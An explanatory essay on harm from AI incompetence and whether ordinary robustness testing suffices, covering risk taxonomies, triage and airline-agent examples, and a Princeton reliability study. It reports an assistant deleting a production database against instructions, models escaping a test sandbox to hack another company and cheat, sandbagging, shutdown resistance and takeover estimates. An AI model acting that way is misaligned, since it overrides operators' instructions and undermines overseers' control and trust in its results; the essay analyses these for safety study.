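# Harm from AI incompetence and whether ordinary robustness testing is enough to prevent it

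## What does it mean for an AI system to cause harm through incompetence?

An AI system causes harm through incompetence when it lacks the ability, knowledge or reliability its task requires and so does damage that nobody involved wants. For example, New York City's public chatbot gave business owners illegal advice, and an assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists both among the cases in which systems that looked capable in internal assessments failed once people relied on them.

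According to an influential view, established engineering methods can deal with this danger. Developers measure how accurately the system does its task, check that it still does it when conditions vary, and repair what fails. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) relied on this view in setting out how developers should test frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI systems. It proposed new tests for other dangers but left incompetence out of scope, remarking that existing tests of accuracy and robustness would be most relevant to it. It did not claim that ordinary testing is enough to prevent serious harm from incompetence, which is the claim in dispute.

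### Mistake, misuse, misalignment and structural risk

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) classifies the ways AI can cause harm by who, if anyone, intends it. In misuse, the user deliberately gets the system to cause harm against the developer's intent, as when a hacker uses it in an attack on critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. For example, it might give confident answers that survive human checking while knowing they are false.

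An AI system makes a mistake when it produces a short sequence of outputs that directly cause harm, without knowing that they will have harmful consequences the developer did not intend. The standard example is an AI agent (a system that takes actions rather than only answering questions) that runs a power grid. The agent doesn't know that a transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line and burns it out, and the power fails.

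Structural risk covers harm for which no single person or system is at fault. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, illustrated it with the railways of 1914. Interlocking timetables forced European governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation, and some historians think this helped cause the First World War, even though the trains ran as their builders intended. They suggest that it may be more useful to ask why a slope became so steep than what set off the avalanche.

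A harm counts as a mistake rather than misalignment if the system did not know its outputs would cause it. Shah and colleagues use "know" broadly, to include anything present in the system or its training. The definition covers only harm caused by a short sequence of outputs, so it excludes slow social change. If the user intended the harm, it counts as misuse, however little the system understood.

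Some mistakes come from a lack of ability. One system recommended glue to keep the cheese on a pizza because it failed to recognise sarcasm. Other mistakes come from missing information. Doctors and nurses share a lot by word of mouth, so a system that sees only the digital records, however well it reads them, may make a bad decision because it lacks information that everyone on the ward has heard.

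Other writers divide the field more coarsely. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use "accidents" for harm from any system that behaves in unintended ways. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Both "accident" and "malfunction" cover harm whether or not the system knew what it was doing. The distinction matters for testing because a system that knows it is doing wrong may behave well while somebody is watching.

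Real cases can fit more than one of these categories, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge. After a self-driving Uber car killed someone in early 2018, commentators blamed its vision system, which would have made the crash a mistake. Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount that investigators later found the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off, so better vision would not have prevented the death. The engineers feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. The Replit case is hard to classify for a different reason. Rabanser and colleagues treat it as a failure of reliability, yet the assistant had an explicit instruction not to do what it did, and an outsider cannot easily tell whether it "knew".

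### Ability, reliability, robustness and propensity

Imagine that a hospital puts an AI assistant at the entrance to its emergency department. The assistant talks to arriving patients and rates the urgency of each case from 1, the most urgent, to 5. Being good at this could mean several things.

The triage system's ability is whether it can reach the right rating at its best, given a clear account of the symptoms and a well-made prompt. Its reliability is how dependably it does so. Suppose it rates 90 cases in 100 correctly. If it always gets the same ten wrong, and all of them are infants with a fever, staff can send infants straight to a nurse. If it instead has a one in ten chance of failing on any patient, staff can't take such a precaution, even though the average accuracy is the same. Rabanser and colleagues therefore divide reliability into consistency across repeated runs, robustness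 to changed conditions, predictability (above all, whether the system's stated confidence matches its success) and safety, meaning a limit on how bad the failures get. Safety matters because, as *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) observes, most failures of AI agents are benign but some are catastrophic, a difference that an average hides.

Robustness is part of reliability in this scheme, but it needs separate attention because the trouble comes from the system's surroundings. For example, a frightened patient may ramble, or a database may start returning its columns in a different order. Rabanser and colleagues hold that every part of reliability is independent of raw ability, so a highly capable system can be unreliable and a modest one can be dependable within its limits.

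*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) draws a related distinction between competence, which is having an ability, and performance, which is displaying it successfully. By that definition, an assistant with the skill to rate every patient is competent even if it displays that skill only two times in three. A hospital needs a stricter definition, under which any harm to patients from the other third of cases also counts as harm from incompetence.

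Propensity is something else again. In the informal wording of *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), capabilities are what a system can do and propensities what it tends to do. The difference shows in the mathematics. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from a formula that psychologists use for human tests:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

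Here θ is the ability of the test-taker, b the difficulty of the task, a the sharpness of the change from likely failure to likely success, and σ an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. When ability equals difficulty the chance of success is one half, and more ability always raises it. Tendencies do not behave like this, since too much and too little can both spoil the result. So the researchers multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

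P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ))

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, b₁ and b₂ are the edges of the acceptable range, and A scales the curve so that its peak is 1. Without the upper edge, the formula reduces to the one for ability. Their example is a system that likes red and must pick the pot with more money in it. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight liking for red leads to the wrong choice, but if the blue pot holds $200, only a strong liking does.

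One measured propensity is ultracrepidarianism, a readiness to make claims about subjects one knows nothing about. A triage assistant with too much of it would rate a patient based on two vague words, while one with too little would refer every patient to a doctor and stall the queue. Across six families of language models, ability and propensity together predicted success better than either did alone, so a poor result on a task doesn't prove that a model lacks skill.

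### Testing a triage assistant

Ordinary robustness testing measures how well a system does its intended task under normal and varied conditions, on the assumption that neither the system nor anyone else is trying to defeat the test. To test its system this way, the hospital would collect cases whose urgency experienced clinicians agree on, run each one several times, reword some, and cut off access to the laboratory database during others. The hospital should worry about a low score, or a high score that drops sharply after a change no doctor would consider relevant.

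In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked physicians and five language models whether patients could look after themselves at home, should see a clinician, or needed a test or referral. On the original descriptions, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 91.7% and the physicians 90.5%. When the researchers made the patients' language more emotional and colloquial, GPT-4o's accuracy dropped by about ten points, far more than the physicians' did.

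Rewriting a case might change its medical content as well as its tone, so the researchers repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority verdict had stayed the same. Averaged over changes of tone and of the patient's gender, accuracy still fell by 3.6 points for GPT-4o and 13 points for the open model Qwen2.5-32B, while the physicians' accuracy changed by less than one point. MedGemma-27B, a medical model, started with the lowest accuracy but lost only 1.3 points, which supports the view that ability and robustness are separate.

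*LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and changed how they received information. Earlier studies gave models a completed record, whereas a triage nurse has to build one through conversation. The researchers scored agreement with the correct urgency rating on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is what would be expected by chance, and large errors count more than small ones. With complete records, the best of six models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.701. The researchers then revealed conversations piece by piece and let each model choose when to commit to a rating. On 50 of these conversations, no model scored above 0.295, while three emergency clinicians each scored at least 0.887.

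The models based their ratings mainly on the patient's opening complaint, and deleting later parts of the conversation hardly changed the ratings. A language model wrote those 50 conversations, so they are an imperfect substitute for conversations with real patients, but the models also relied mainly on the opening complaint in conversations written by clinicians.

A dangerous-capability evaluation would examine the underlying model rather than its use in the waiting room. It tests whether the model can do something that could enable extreme harm, which for Shevlane and colleagues includes tens of thousands of deaths. For example, the model might be able to talk an amateur through making a pathogen, or break into the hospital's network. Testers can't let an amateur build a weapon to find out, so they use substitutes. Shah and colleagues describe multiple-choice exams on pathogen synthesis,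 and trials that measure how much AI help improves people's performance at a difficult task. Testers also try to draw out everything the model can do, as a determined attacker would. On one cybersecurity benchmark, techniques including tool access and step-by-step reasoning raised a score as much as twentyfold.

A high score on a dangerous-capability test is a cause for concern. The knowledge of infectious disease that helps the assistant do well in the hospital's evaluation may also give it an alarming score on this test. The error to worry about in a robustness test is overestimating how reliable the system is, whereas in a dangerous-capability test it is underestimating what the system can do.

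A propensity evaluation, also called an alignment evaluation, tests how a model tends to use its abilities. Shevlane and colleagues want these evaluations to check whether a model pursues its own goals or resists being shut down. With the triage assistant, testers might mention that management judges the department on waiting times, then watch whether it downgrades patients it had just rated urgent. They might also tell it that a nurse is about to switch it off and see whether it resists. Evidence that the assistant had recognised an emergency and concealed it would be alarming even if its average accuracy were very high.

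This test and the hospital's own can overlap. Gourabathina and colleagues found that most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and suggest that training for general helpfulness and harmlessness may be the reason. If so, an ordinary accuracy test detected a propensity.

Danger and misalignment do not always occur together. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, points out that a model may obediently help a malicious user, or may break rules while trying to be helpful. The two can also occur together for reasons other than a lack of skill. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing a cybersecurity test had found a way out of their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained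 information that helped them cheat.

### Incompetence and misdirected competence

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the rival meanings of "AI alignment", distinguish two kinds of harm. Harms from misdirected competence arise because a system is highly competent at some set of tasks, while harms from incompetence arise because it is incompetent at some set of tasks. A system that capably helps a hacker or schemes against its overseers causes the first kind, and a chatbot that invents the law causes the second.

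The same paper notes that some researchers call a system aligned when it reliably does what people want, so they count every performance failure, including every invented fact, as misalignment. Shah and colleagues use "misalignment" only for harm that the system knowingly causes.

Researchers classify biased AI systems in different ways. Jha and colleagues count predictive-policing software that has learned shallow or biased associations from its data as a case of incompetence. Shah and colleagues classify biased loan decisions as misalignment, because the cause lies inside the system. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues use the term "propensity" for the fault in software that can assign staff well but favours one gender or age group. Ordinary testing can catch all of these faults if someone thinks to compare the groups. How much of the harm from incompetence such testing can catch therefore depends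 partly on whether "incompetence" includes bias.

Jha and colleagues draw the distinction mainly to show that reducing one kind of harm may increase the other. If developers make a model less prone to hallucinate (state falsehoods as fact), the triage assistant becomes safer. A researcher who worries about AI systems escaping human control may still object that the model is now more competent at everything, including deception if it were ever inclined to deceive. Likewise, a model that better understands its own situation may make fewer mistakes but also be more able to sandbag (deliberately underperform on a test). The argument is conceptual so far. Jha and colleagues offer both trade-offs as questions for experiment and report no measurements of their size.

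## Why do programmes for evaluating frontier models leave incompetence to ordinary testing?

The case for leaving incompetence to ordinary testing rests on two claims. Shevlane and colleagues wrote in 2023 that suitable tests for it already exist, and Shah and colleagues argued in 2025 that unintended mistakes are unlikely to cause harm on the largest scale.

### What the new evaluations were for

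By 2023 developers already tested language models for gender and racial bias, truthfulness, toxicity and recitation of copyrighted text. Very few of these tests targeted extreme harm, so Shevlane and colleagues proposed adding evaluations of dangerous capabilities and alignment. They left out two kinds of risk that they considered important. The first was structural risk, which depends too heavily on things outside the model for model tests to reveal much about it. The second was the risk of models "incompetently performing important tasks", on which they cited 2022 work by Raji and colleagues. They thought existing tests were the most relevant for this risk.

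This claim is only about where to look for evidence of incompetence, not how good that evidence is, how much of it a developer needs or whether anyone collects it.

The new evaluations also focus on models rather than applications. The European Union's draft AI Act classified risks by application, with a list of "high-risk" uses. Shevlane and colleagues wanted tools for judging both, but concentrated on models because one with dangerous capabilities could do harm even in a seemingly harmless application. Incompetence is hard to judge without knowing the application, because a wrong word that does no harm in a birthday poem may be fatal in a prescription.

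Shah and colleagues distinguish misalignment from mistakes by where the cause of the harm lies. The cause of misalignment is in the system or its training, so testers can in principle find it by examining the model, but to find mistakes they also have to examine the setting. Suppose an AI system makes a joke about death that would normally be funny, but the user is at a funeral and hasn't told it so. Inspecting the model would not reveal the problem. A developer testing a general-purpose model before release cannot know every setting in which customers will use it.

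Dangerous-capability evaluations can't double as tests of incompetence either, because evaluators treat a low score as a sign of safety. Shevlane and colleagues' rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming it is misused or misaligned. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as Shah and colleagues described it in 2025, followed similar logic for misuse. Evaluators checked whether a model could cause harm, and the company added security and deployment safeguards if it could. If the model did badly, the company could argue that it was safe because it couldn't do the damage. A model that bungles a chemistry task would therefore pass such an evaluation, even though the same failure would be a reason not to let it run a chemical plant.

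### DeepMind's argument about severe harm

Shah and colleagues are concerned with severe harm, which they define as incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity. For many lesser risks they favour releasing a technology in stages, watching for problems and then fixing them. Severe harm calls for precautions in advance, since nobody can afford to wait for the first incident. They therefore had to choose which sources of severe harm to prepare for, and they left out mistakes. Their reasoning comes down to five premises:

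1. When an AI system makes a mistake, there is no adversary trying to cause the harm or get round the safeguards.
2. Safety engineering, which includes testing, has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely.
3. Safety engineering should work about as well on AI mistakes as on human ones, as long as people continue to apply it.
4. Where people have to defend against adversaries, the same defences should also prevent harm from mistakes.
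5. More capable AI systems make fewer mistakes, and many people are already working to make AI systems more capable.

They conclude that severe harm is significantly less likely to come from mistakes than from misuse or misalignment, and that mistakes should not be a major focus of work on severe harm. This comparison could be correct even if the danger from mistakes were considerable.

Incompetence involves no adversary by definition, since harm with an adversary behind it counts as misuse or misalignment. This matters because an adversary would deliberately look for the one case that the testers missed. *Google Lays Out Its Safety Plans*, a 2025 commentary on the DeepMind paper, supports this part of the argument. It argues that fixing mistakes is what intelligence is for, and that where there is no intelligent opponent, people can use their own intelligence and the AI's to fix them like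 any other problem.

The other four premises are empirical. The good record on human mistakes is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, it partly reflects the high bar for severe harm. Hardly anything harms humanity as a whole, so the rarity of such disasters is little evidence of how well safety engineering works. Shevlane and colleagues give the premise some independent support by remarking that even well-resourced terrorist groups determined to cause extreme harm often fail. If extreme harm is that hard to cause on purpose, it should usually be harder to cause by accident.

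We can only predict whether the record for people will carry over to AI. Many workplace precautions rely on one person noticing another's error, as when a pharmacist queries a prescription for ten times the normal dose. These precautions may work less well if an AI system makes errors that a person wouldn't expect, or if a hospital uses the same model to write prescriptions and to check them.

Only some defences against adversaries also stop accidents. A password keeps intruders out, but it doesn't stop an authorised employee from deleting the wrong file. Replit's assistant deleted a database it already had access to, so stronger protection against outsiders would not have helped. The measures that Shah and colleagues propose against misalignment are more useful here because they treat the AI system itself as an untrusted insider, limiting its access and monitoring what it does. If Replit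 had denied its assistant permission to delete production data, the database would have survived whether the assistant was malicious or confused.

*Google Lays Out Its Safety Plans* also criticises the four categories of risk for sorting harms by who is to blame, which may make them a poor guide to how harms come about. For example, they don't fit well when an AI system does exactly what the user asked but the user was wrong. The commentary suggests widening the category of mistakes to include human ones. Ordinary testing would be little help with these, because a system passes if it carries out a bad instruction perfectly.

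### Bans, shields and staged deployment

Shah and colleagues propose making AI systems more capable as the main remedy for mistakes. They recommend three other remedies where a developer needs more assurance that a mistake won't cause severe harm.

The simplest measure is to keep AI systems out of situations with extreme stakes. They argue that there are few settings in which a small number of actions could cause severe harm without an adversary's involvement, so people could ban AI from those settings without giving up much. They point out that in 2024 the leaders of the United States and China affirmed the need to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. But they find severe mistakes most plausible in research that could produce harmful technologies and in military applications, the latter because competition may lead armed forces to deploy AI despite the risk. The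 same competition makes a ban on military use less dependable.

A shield is a separate check that determines whether each action an AI system proposes is safe before allowing it to take effect. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI system for cooling data centres, whose engineers used a shield, among other methods, to keep the data centre within its safe operating limits. The method suits this kind of task because engineers can define "safe" in advance. They can know which conditions would damage the equipment without knowing the best way to cool the building.

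The benefit depends on whether the shield and the system fail in the same cases. Suppose that the system proposes a dangerous action once in every 1,000, and the shield misses one dangerous proposal in 100. If the shield's misses have nothing to do with the system's errors, a dangerous action gets through once in 100,000:

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

Now suppose the shield is a second AI model with much the same training, so the two tend to make mistakes on the same cases. If the shield misses half of the dangerous proposals, one action in 2,000 is dangerous and goes ahead, which is hardly better than having no shield. A shield also would not have stopped the joke at the funeral unless it had information that the system lacked.

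In staged deployment, a developer first uses a system where failures would do little harm. The developer makes the system as robust as possible, tests it in a wide variety of settings, fixes what goes wrong and moves to higher-stakes uses as evidence of its reliability accumulates. Makers of self-driving cars have worked this way. Shevlane and colleagues recommend the same approach for frontier models, partly because nobody can fully anticipate before release how a model will behave in a complex environment, where users may find new applications for it or it may have to interact with other AI systems.

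Staged deployment works by observing failures and repairing them, a method Shah and colleagues consider inadequate for severe harm. It can still prevent severe harm if dangerous flaws show up early in a milder form. That requires each stage to resemble the next, and the system not to change too abruptly between them. Shah and colleagues assume that general capabilities will improve fairly smoothly as developers add computing power, data and research effort. They can tolerate surprises that are not too large, too frequent or too general. *Google Lays Out Its Safety Plans* disputes that this assumption is safe, arguing that behaviour can change abruptly once a system becomes capable enough for new strategies to work, even if its underlying ability has grown gradually.

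### The older distinction between motivation and competence

Before either paper appeared, researchers were already separating what an AI system is trying to do from how well it does it. In 2018 Paul Christiano, who later co-wrote the paper by Shevlane and colleagues, defined an AI system as aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. He compared it to a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to help. The assistant might mistakenly buy apples for an employer who prefers oranges, or fail to foresee a bad side effect, and would still be aligned. More knowledge would make the assistant better at the job but no more aligned.

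Rohin Shah, later first author on the DeepMind paper, argued that the definition isolates the most urgent part of the problem, which is getting an AI system to try to do what people want. Developers also have to make the system competent enough to succeed. A well-motivated system will still make mistakes, but he thought it much less likely to cause something like human extinction, although it could do so by building a badly motivated successor.

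Shah contrasted this with an older approach, in which developers write down a goal and build a system that pursues it as effectively as possible. A slight error in the goal can have terrible results, because a powerful system will push the difference between what the developers wrote and what they meant to an extreme. He argued that a slight lack of competence probably leads to a small problem. He also argued from experience with people that it is easy to imagine someone who sincerely tries to help, and much harder to imagine someone who could work out the best action for any goal.

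The computer engineer Wei Dai accepted that the division was useful but denied that it separates urgent problems from less urgent ones. Some problems that he considered crucial fall under "competence", such as helping people to understand their values and protecting those values from manipulation. An AI system whose goal really is to help might give people new powers faster than their moral thinking can adapt. It might also produce moral arguments, at people's request, that are wrong but extremely persuasive.

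Shah replied that a well-motivated system would probably realise that it should help people understand their values, and that it should avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until they do. Dai asked how it could tell which actions those were before it knew what people value. Shah answered that it only needs to recognise what a person would find alarming and ask first, much as employees know which decisions to take to a manager. Dai doubted that asking would be safe, since people can give bad answers to questions far outside their experience.

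The two sides moved closer on what the division between motivation and competence implies. Shah said he would support using it if it didn't suggest that motivation is urgent and competence is not. Christiano regretted having described the problems outside his definition as less urgent, because a definition shouldn't imply priorities. He still thought motivation was more important, and estimated that work on the corruption of human values was perhaps ten times less cost-effective. Dai thought the two dangers were comparable in size.

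Dai's objection implies that ordinary testing cannot deal with every problem of competence. Testers measure accuracy by comparing a system's answers with correct ones, and there is no agreed set of correct answers about what people should value.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of alignment, questioned whether there is a line between motivation and competence. Her example was a system that uses inverse reinforcement learning, a method of inferring what people want from how they behave. If its assumptions about human behaviour are bad enough, it will infer an entirely wrong goal and pursue it. One could say the system is trying to do what the user wants but is wrong about what that is, or that it is pursuing something else. She saw no clear point at which the first description stops applying and the second starts. She also warned that a well-intentioned system could mistakenly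 produce a sophisticated plan that is catastrophic for the user.

Shah judged that the system in her example was not aligned, though he conceded that the case was fuzzy. He thought that with full information about a situation, it would usually be clear whether a system was trying to help. He defended working with an imperfect concept with an analogy. Suppose you have to say whether 21 tosses of a fair coin will produce more heads or more tails. You could build a simple machine that reports each toss with a 1% chance of error, or attempt a perfect machine that you have only a 50% chance of finishing in time. The simple machine gets the majority right about 97% of the time, because its errors matter only when the count is close. Attempting the perfect machine gives the right answer 75% of the time, if you guess whenever it isn't ready. Similarly, a feasible approach that deals with most of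 the danger may be better than a complete solution that arrives too late. The analogy supports working on motivation only if the failures left over are few and mostly harmless, which Dai and Kosoy doubted.

In the 2025 paper, Shah and colleagues address Kosoy's question by using "know" broadly, to cover even reasons that the system can't put into words. If researchers could train a probe, a simple program that reads the model's internal activity, to detect such a reason, that would be one sign that the system has it. By that standard, a system that has learned the wrong goal from its training is misaligned, even if it seems to be sincerely trying to help. This leaves less to ordinary testing than Christiano's definition did, but applying it requires finding out what is going on inside the model.

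### Does greater capability solve the problem?

Companies have strong commercial reasons to make their models more capable, and greater capability is one remedy for mistakes. The argument for this remedy is strongest for errors like failing to recognise sarcasm, which a better language model should make less often.

This argument is weaker where information is missing. A more capable system may be better at noticing that it needs to ask, but it can't read a record that nobody wrote. In the DeepMind paper, Shah and colleagues recognise that some techniques for making systems more capable could add to the difficulty. If a system splits a large task into nested sub-tasks, the part that works on a sub-task may not know the goals and constraints of the whole, and the part that combines the results may not know how the others produced them. They compare this to the Challenger space shuttle disaster,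 in which senior managers did not take concerns from lower-level staff seriously enough.

Capability can also improve unevenly. Jha and colleagues illustrate how a model can improve at mathematics while becoming more prone to state falsehoods. They point out that OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, released in 2025, hallucinated more often than the company's GPT-4.5 on PersonQA, a test of factual questions about people. A developer therefore can't infer fewer mistakes on one task from a higher score on another, though one comparison between models that are now old doesn't show that capability generally makes hallucination worse.

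Even if a better model makes fewer mistakes per task, people may give it more tasks and more important ones. A rough formula for the harm to expect from mistakes is:

expected harm = number of tasks × chance of a mistake per task × average harm per mistake

Suppose a new model makes a tenth as many mistakes per task, but its users give it a hundred times as many tasks. If the average mistake does as much harm as before, total harm rises tenfold. Shah and colleagues themselves expect the potential harm from mistakes to increase significantly as AI systems act more in the world.

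*Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, an analysis by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives reasons to expect heavier use. People restrict what a weak system can do and check its outputs, especially where errors would be serious. Companies will probably run powerful systems autonomously on a massive scale, with far wider permissions, because that will be very productive. Redwood Research makes this point about misalignment, but it applies equally to mistakes, since human checking catches both.

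Greater capability also increases dangers other than mistakes, and Redwood Research gives two further reasons why it makes misalignment more dangerous. The first is that systems that can do more reasoning in a form people can't read are more likely to end up deceiving their developers unnoticed. The second is that more capable systems are better able to sabotage safety work, escape control or acquire power.

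Redwood Research roughly estimates the total risk, assuming a company makes no special effort against misalignment that is hard to spot. For AI systems that speed up AI research threefold, it judges the risk about as bad as a 0.25% chance of an AI takeover. The figure rises to 5% for a tenfold speed-up and to 25% for systems just able to automate AI research fully. These are one organisation's guesses, which it calls very uncertain, but they matter here because they rise with capability. The risk of misuse also tends to grow with capability since, as Shevlane and colleagues observe, models that excel at a wider range of tasks create more opportunities to cause harm.

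Jha and colleagues describe an objection to reducing hallucination that is based on these dangers. The objection is a reason not to treat capability as a safety measure, but it supports DeepMind's order of priorities. If companies will make their systems more capable anyway, mistakes per task will tend to fall without much help from safety researchers, while the danger from misalignment will grow unless someone works on it. A developer that cites a falling error rate as evidence of safety has therefore accounted for only one of the risks that its improvements affect.

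## How does robustness testing work, and how reliable does it find today's AI agents?

An error rate also leaves out much of what makes a system reliable. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power separately assess consistency, robustness, predictability and the severity of failures. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University adapted that practice to AI agents. They defined twelve scores covering these four parts of reliability and applied them to 15 models.

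An airline might want an AI agent to handle customer service. The agent would talk to passengers, look up their bookings, change flights, cancel tickets and issue refunds. The airline would need to know how reliable the agent is before letting it work unsupervised.

### Defining the task and its limits

Testers have to decide what counts as a failure before they run any tests. Refunding the wrong amount is an obvious one. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* recommends also counting unacceptable ways of reaching the right result, such as reading another passenger's records or acting without permission. An agent that notices it lacks information and passes the case to a person has behaved reliably, so testers should give it credit.

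The airline also has to state the conditions the test covers, including who the users are, what they will ask for and which tools the agent has. If every test conversation is in English, good results are weak evidence that the agent will work for passengers who write in French. The results apply only to the exact system the airline tested, so *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* advises developers to document every change to the model, its instructions or its tools, and to retest whatever the change affects.

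Mistakes in a test can make an agent look worse than it is. One of the two benchmarks in the Princeton study, τ-bench, simulates airline customer service. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. When they compared the two sets, accuracy was much higher on the 26 tasks than on the original 50. The agents' confidence also matched their results better, because the wrong answer keys had made some confident, correct agents look overconfident.

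### Repeating each task

The researchers ran every task five times under the same conditions. Language models normally choose each word partly at random, so the researchers turned this randomness off in models where this was possible. Results can still vary between runs because of rounding differences that depend on how many requests a server is processing at once.

Their main measure of consistency is:

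outcome consistency = (1/T) × Σ (2p − 1)²

Here T is the number of tasks, p is the share of runs on a given task that succeeded, and Σ is the sum over all tasks. A task contributes 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

Suppose one agent has a 90% chance of success on every task. Its consistency is (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64, and its chance of passing the same task five times in a row is 0.9⁵, or 59%. A second agent always passes nine tasks in ten and always fails the tenth. Its average success rate is also 90%, but its consistency is 1.

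A high score doesn't by itself show that an agent performs well, since an agent that fails every task every time also scores 1. Using only five runs also tends to make an agent look more consistent than it is, because it will sometimes pass or fail all five by luck. Over repeated five-run tests, the formula gives the first agent an average score of about 0.71 instead of 0.64, and an agent whose success is a coin toss averages 0.2 instead of 0.

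Rabanser and colleagues also measured whether the agent took the same kinds of action each time it repeated a task, whether it took them in the same order, and how much the time and cost varied. An airline that has to show an auditor how it handles refunds will have trouble if the agent follows a different procedure each time. The researchers suggest leaving these measures out for creative work, where variety may be welcome.

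### Changing the conditions

To test robustness, the researchers changed one thing at a time and measured how much accuracy fell. They had a language model write five paraphrases of each instruction, for example changing "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan". In another set of runs, they injected faults, such as failed logins and broken tool calls, at a fixed rate of 20%. In a third set, they changed the format of the data in ways such as renaming fields or writing dates differently.

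They calculated the same ratio for each kind of change:

robustness = accuracy under the changed conditions ÷ normal accuracy, up to a maximum of 1

If the airline's agent completes 80% of tasks normally and 60% after rewording, its robustness to rewording is 60/80, or 0.75. An agent that drops from 40% to 30% gets the same score, which lets testers compare strong and weak agents. But because the ratio uses averages, it can miss changes that cancel out. If rewording makes an agent fail ten tasks it used to pass and pass ten it used to fail, the ratio is still 1, even though twenty customers would get a different result.

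All of these changes imitate ordinary variation and accidents. The study leaves out deliberate attacks, in which someone searches for wording that makes the agent fail.

### Asking the agent how sure it is

After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence that it had succeeded. An airline could use such ratings to decide which cases a person should check. They scored the ratings with a version of the Brier score, a measure that forecasters use:

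predictability = 1 − (1/T) × Σ (c − y)²

Here c is the agent's confidence on a task, from 0 to 1, and y is 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. The penalty is close to 0 for a confident success and close to 1 for a confident failure.

The score combines two qualities. Calibration means that an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate. For example, it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it claims 80% confidence. Discrimination means that the agent is more confident when it is right than when wrong. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90 of 100 tasks and reports 90% confidence every time. It is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.91, but its ratings don't help anyone find the ten failures. An agent that reports 99% on its 90 successes and 20% on its ten failures scores 0.996. Its calibration is slightly worse, but staff would know which ten tasks to check.

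### Grading the damage

For the last part of the test, a second language model reads the record of each task and looks for broken rules. The rules for the airline tasks were that the agent must make no unauthorised changes, charge and refund the right amounts, verify customers' identity, and not let anyone talk it out of the airline's policies. A low-severity violation counts 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a high one 1. If the agent breaks several rules in one task, only the worst counts. The safety score is then:

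safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

An agent with four low-severity violations in 100 tasks gets a safety score of 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99. An agent with a single high-severity violation gets the same score, 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99, even if that violation was deleting a database, as Replit's assistant did. Rabanser and colleagues recognise that averages can hide rare disasters, so they keep safety out of their overall reliability score and treat any decline in safety as a separate warning. But the safety score is itself an average, so the airline would still need to read the individual violations.

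### What the Princeton study found

The 15 models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and ranged from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku in early 2024 to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 2026. Besides the 26 airline tasks, the models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that requires browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps.

Over those 24 months, accuracy rose substantially, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the more structured airline tasks may make consistent behaviour easier, though they don't rule out other explanations.

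Most of the models did nearly as well as before when tools failed or data arrived in a new format, but some did noticeably worse when the instructions were merely reworded. The latest models handled rewording modestly better. The good results on tool failures and format changes may partly reflect mild tests, since the researchers tried only some of the changes that an agent would meet in practice.

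Calibration improved noticeably, particularly in Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. So on tasks like GAIA's, when a new model gives 80% confidence in its answers, a user could trust that about 80% are right and still have little idea which ones to check.

Newer models also broke fewer rules, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation in every model was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

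Consistency remained low. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again, and although they tended to use the same kinds of action each time, they used them in different orders. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways of attempting a task, so their runs can differ more.

The researchers' overall score makes progress look somewhat smaller because it leaves out safety, where newer models clearly improved. It also includes robustness to faults and format changes, where most models already scored too high to improve much. The finding about consistency doesn't depend on these choices, because it concerns a single measure.

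The study has other limits, most of which its authors point out. Two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and with 26 airline tasks, each task accounts for almost four percentage points of accuracy. The researchers used only one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) for each benchmark, and another might have given different results. The language model that graded violations can make mistakes. Turning off the randomness may have made the agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy.

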